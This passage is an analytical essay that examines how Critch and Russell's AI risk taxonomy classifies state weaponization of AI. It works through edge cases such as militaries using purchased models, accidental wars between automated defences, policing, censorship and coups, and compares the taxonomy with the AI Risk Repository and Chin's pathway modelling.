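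Critch and Russell argue that a plan for making an AI system benefit society has to consider at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society. Satisfying the users would not be enough. In the Corrupt Mediator story, the officials who use the system are satisfied and get relief from their daily disputes, but the rest of society gets more wars.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 participants. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a social or political question. The AI system drafted a statement of their common ground, then revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated them clearer and less biased. Participants' views also often moved closer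 together.

These results are encouraging, but the participants were not bargaining over anything and had no agreement to keep afterwards. Their approval of a statement is also not evidence that it would prevent a later conflict, since the officials in the Corrupt Mediator might have rated their software just as highly.

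## Which cases the category covers and how others have used it

Critch and Russell aim their Type 6 proposals at states that might go to war, but their figure has two different criteria for which states the type covers. The last question in the decision tree is whether the AI's creators are primarily state actors, acting on behalf of a government body. The description of Type 6 next to it covers AI "deployed by states in war, civil war, or law enforcement". A state can deploy AI it did not create, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's Claude.

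Other passages support both readings. Critch and Russell write that Types 2 to 6 classify risks by the intentions of the technology's creators, which favours the question over the description. But they describe Type 1 as harm where nobody is uniquely accountable for the technology's "creation or use". Their section on criminals is mostly about people who modify someone else's software. In one example, a malicious person alters a therapy program so that it delivers psychological trauma. The program's creators meant to help people, so the questions would lead to Type 2 or Type 3, not the type under which the example appears.

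Critch and Russell match remedies to the people who are accountable, so the choice of reading affects what anyone should do about a case.

### Weapons that a state builds and models that it buys

A government laboratory that builds attack drones may fall outside Type 6 unless the enemy's society counts among those at risk. The figure names a military as an example of a unified group, but the third question is whether the creators expect the technology to pose a substantial risk to society, and weapons engineers often believe that they are making their society safer. Engineers who expected their drones only to deter an attack could sincerely answer no, and a later massacre would then be Type 3, worse than expected.

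The fourth question is easier to pass because it is only whether the creators intend the AI to harm anyone. They need not want the harm that results. If they built the drones to kill enemy soldiers and the army later used them to attack a city, even an attack that appalled the engineers would still be Type 6.

An army's use of a company's general-purpose model is much harder to classify. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, such models have made it easier for states with smaller economies to bring AI into their armed forces, since these states would otherwise need many skilled people and a lot of computing power to build a usable model. The Center also lists systems that armies have used for precision targeting in active conflicts, including Israel's Lavender and Gospel and the MetaConstellation platform from the American company Palantir.

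A contractor that builds a targeting platform for an army is plausibly acting on behalf of a government, but the maker of a model used by students, accountants and soldiers is not. If the model's developers foresaw the military use and sold it anyway, the tree leads to Type 4. If they foresaw no harm, it leads to Type 3 at most. An army could therefore massacre civilians with a purchased model, and the massacre would be classified as a software company's indifference. Critch and Russell's remedies for indifference include outside audits of the company, but Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude, so an auditor at Anthropic would have learned little about that use.

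Sometimes the company does not even want the state as a user. The AI Incident Database's *National security stakeholders* page lists a case in which an operator linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for cyber espionage. Anthropic was not acting on behalf of the Chinese government.

One way to keep the question about creators useful is to count anyone who adapts a model as the creator of the resulting system. An army that connects a general-purpose model to its maps, sensors and weapons has created a targeting system, even if it trained nothing itself. This seems right for targeting, but it works less well for a spy who types instructions into a finished product, because the spy has created very little.

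### A war that neither side wanted

If two rival states automate their air defences, one system could mistake a fault for an attack and respond, and the other could then respond in turn. This is a realistic possibility. Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) describes an accelerating race to integrate AI into military command systems, and warns that reversing course becomes difficult as institutions come to depend on these systems.

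If we consider either state alone, the case can be classified as Type 6, because one government built the system, knew it was dangerous, and intended it to harm attackers. But the war came from the interaction of two systems, and no single group created both. On that view, the answer to the opening question is no, and the case is Type 1, like the interacting trading algorithms of the 2010 flash crash.

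Type 1 is the better classification, since correcting either government alone might not have prevented the war. Type 1's remedies fit less well, because few armies would open their command systems to the worldwide monitoring that Critch and Russell want. Two governments that both want to avoid an accidental war have more use for the mediation tools they propose under Type 6.

Other researchers treat unintended war as a form of misuse rather than a separate kind of problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists automated systems that cause unintended escalation by miscalculating or by undermining nuclear deterrence, alongside new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, which somebody would have to build on purpose.

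### Policing and censorship

Critch and Russell classify "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", a numbered story that involves police, as Type 1 rather than state weaponization. In the story, scientists release an algorithm that uses information anyone can find or buy to predict the answers to questions about a person. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and more of them turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and social media posts about the arrests make the algorithm's predictions about those people even more negative.

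A single team of scientists seems to have developed this algorithm, so it would not be Type 1 on a strict reading of the opening question. It was presumably classed as Type 1 because so many employers and police forces share responsibility for its use. This is further evidence that Critch and Russell were not always thinking only of the creators.

None of the people in the story sets out to oppress anyone. An interior ministry might, however, build a system to read private messages and identify people organising protests, so that the police can detain them. If the ministry recognises that detention harms them, the case is Type 6. If the ministry instead builds the system to find violent offenders, learns in testing that it also flags peaceful critics, and keeps it because crime is falling, the case is Type 4, since the harm to the critics is a side effect that the ministry accepts.

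Critics may be treated the same way in both versions, so to tell the versions apart, an investigator would need evidence of what the ministry wanted. A government that suppresses dissent has a strong incentive to describe its purpose as public order. The wording of the fourth question adds to the difficulty because it leaves open whether a lawful arrest counts as harm. If arresting a violent offender counts, the answer is yes for almost every policing system, and the side-effect version also becomes Type 6. If lawful arrests don't count, a ministry that has made protest illegal can say it intends no harm.

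The distinction between intending harm and being indifferent to it also matters less for a ministry than for a company. A regulator can force an indifferent company to accept an audit, but an interior ministry may have no regulator above it. Only courts, legislators, voters and foreign governments might restrain it, whether it wants to silence its critics or merely does not mind doing so.

Censorship raises a similar difficulty. According to the AI Incident Database, the American Security Project, a US think tank, reported in June 2025 that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Grok sometimes gave answers in line with Chinese Communist Party propaganda or censorship when asked about sensitive topics in English and Simplified Chinese. The researchers found similar patterns in DeepSeek-R1, a model developed in China.

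The American companies probably did not intend this. Their models may have learned from text that Chinese censors had already shaped. If so, responsibility is spread across the censors, the websites and the companies, which fits Type 1. DeepSeek is harder to classify. If its developers trained the model to satisfy the censors, one could describe them as acting for the government or as a business doing what it had to do to stay open. The second description suggests Type 4. Many companies in authoritarian countries must fit both descriptions, and the only guidance in the tree for classifying them is the word "primarily".

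### Rebels and mutinous officers

Critch and Russell include civil war in their description of Type 6, but a civil war usually has at least one side that is not a government. If the government builds AI weapons to kill rebels, the case is Type 6, but if the rebels build the same weapons, it is Type 5, even though the two sides could do equal harm. The figure's examples of Type 5 are terrorism and "combating law enforcement."

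This may be acceptable while the rebels are a small band, but it is harder to justify once they hold half the country, collect taxes and run courts. Critch and Russell do not say what makes an organisation a government body, or whether other states have to recognise it.

In a coup, officers might seize drones that a state laboratory built and use them against the government. The officers hold state posts, but they are not acting on the government's behalf, at least until they win and become the government. On a strict reading, the case is Type 6 because of what the laboratory intended when it created the drones, regardless of the coup.

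Type 5 would be more useful here because the lock that Critch and Russell propose against criminals would suit the case. A government has a strong reason to stop its officers from turning its weapons against it.

### How Critch and Russell could reply

Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case Types 2 to 6, which they classify by creators' intentions, don't cover every risk. If the company that made a model and the army that used it share responsibility so evenly that neither is primarily accountable, the case can go under Type 1.

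This keeps the taxonomy exhaustive, but it is a poor way to classify the actions of an army that has bought a model and killed people with it. The army is plainly accountable, and grouping its actions with the flash crash would suggest that nobody in particular was to blame.

They would also reply that a taxonomy should be judged by its usefulness, so borderline cases matter little as long as the types still lead people to sensible remedies. The types mostly do. For example, a reader who asks how to restrain a state that uses AI to kill will look under Type 6, whoever wrote the software.

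Going through the tree twice, once for the creators and once for whoever deployed the system, would be a simple change that serves this purpose better. A massacre with a purchased model could then be Type 4 or Type 3 for the company that made the model and Type 6 for the army that used it, and each type would come with a remedy for a different party. Critch later moved in this direction. In his 2025 tree with Tsimerman, an army killing with someone else's software clearly counts as a case of intention by a state.

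### The AI Risk Repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including TASRA, in a public database. They sort the risks both by cause and by kind of harm. They cite TASRA as an example of a causal framework, one that explains how, when or why a risk might arise.

Slattery and colleagues, however, started their own classification of causes from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It classifies AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through the environment or through the system itself. They chose it because it was simple, comprehensive, clearly defined and highly cited. Critch and Russell had called the taxonomy useful but non-exhaustive, because it rests on the assumption that a system's creators share a single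 intention.

Slattery and colleagues handled gaps by classifying a sample of risks, changing the categories that did not work, and repeating the process. The final version classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each of these classifications also has the option "Other", for mixed or unclear cases. This option is a hedge, much as Type 1 is, and accounts for 20 per cent of the answers about who caused the risk and 30 per cent of those about intent. Oddly, Slattery and colleagues did not use "Other" for the cause of any of TASRA's risks, although Type 1 covers risks for which no single party is responsible.

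An army that buys its AI fits their classification well, because a human decision caused the harm, the harm was intentional, and it came after deployment. This combination is also the most common in the database, with 18 per cent of all risks. They define an intentional outcome as one that somebody expected while pursuing a goal, which arguably covers foreseen side effects. Both versions of the interior ministry's system would then count as intentional, without proof of what the ministry wanted. But the classification by cause does not distinguish governments from criminals, so a terrorist with a drone falls under the same three headings as an army with one.

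Slattery and colleagues found TASRA's risks in only four of the 24 categories in the classification by harm, against a median of eight for all the documents. The four are cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; competitive dynamics; governance failure; and lack of capability or robustness. State weaponization almost certainly belongs in the weapons category, the only one of the four that concerns malicious use. This category is number 4.2 in the paper but 4.3 in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the project's website. The website's acknowledgements include both Critch and Russell, for their feedback.

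In their notes on the weapons category, Slattery and colleagues cite TASRA for terrorism and the disruption of law enforcement, its examples of criminal weaponization. They cite other documents for AI that states deploy in conflict. They acknowledge that an autonomous weapon could malfunction and cause unintended harm, but in most cases they attribute the risk to deliberate decisions by the people controlling the weapon. Critch and Russell's last question is instead about the creator.

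The database has a separate category for disinformation, surveillance and influence, but Slattery and colleagues put none of TASRA's risks in it. This is understandable, because they placed each risk in its single most relevant category and relied on the written text without guessing at the intended meaning. The Type 6 section is about war, so anyone who searches the database for state surveillance will not find Type 6.

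TASRA is also missing from Slattery and colleagues' list of the 20 most cited documents in the collection. The last document on the list had 122 citations in November 2025, so TASRA presumably had no more than that. The overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is just as old, had 225.

### Chin's route to war

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, names all six of TASRA's types in a review of earlier work. Chin finds the choice and grouping of risks in this literature fairly subjective, and says the literature lacks step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophe. These criticisms are of the field in general, and neither Chin nor Slattery and colleagues criticise Type 6 in particular, but the war sketch is a good example of the problem Chin describes.

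Chin models six risks, each as a path from a hazard through an event to a consequence. The geopolitical risk is the closest to the war sketch. In it, countries race to develop AI, and the resulting tensions lead to a catastrophic war. The hazard is their destabilised relationship, and almost any event could trigger the conflict. Chin calls the risk second-order because the war is an indirect result of the race and need not involve the use of AI. Chin compares it to the Cold War, when the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union made wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense.

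This gives the states a reason to be in conflict, which the war sketch lacks. It does much less to explain escalation. Chin says that small, unexpected triggers can quickly grow into larger events, which is hard to dispute but adds little to Critch and Russell's account of how tension leads to war. Chin also classifies the risk as unintentional, so it would probably fall under Type 1 in TASRA. Even so, Chin recommends managing relations between the countries, since changing the AI systems would do little to help. This is close to what Critch and Russell propose for Type 6.

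Chin places the other parts of state weaponization elsewhere. Chin lists lethal autonomous weapons as a risk similar to cyberattacks. Surveillance that helps authoritarian regimes is listed as a risk similar to biological and chemical weapons, because someone intends the harm and uses a capable system to cause it. Chin refers here to "state or non-state actors" without distinguishing between them.

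The problem with merging criminal and state weaponization is clearest in Chin's list of measures against intentional harm, which includes detecting malicious use and checking customers' identities. Identity checks could stop a criminal who has to hide who he is, but they wouldn't stop a company from selling a surveillance system to an interior ministry, because the company already knows who its customer is.
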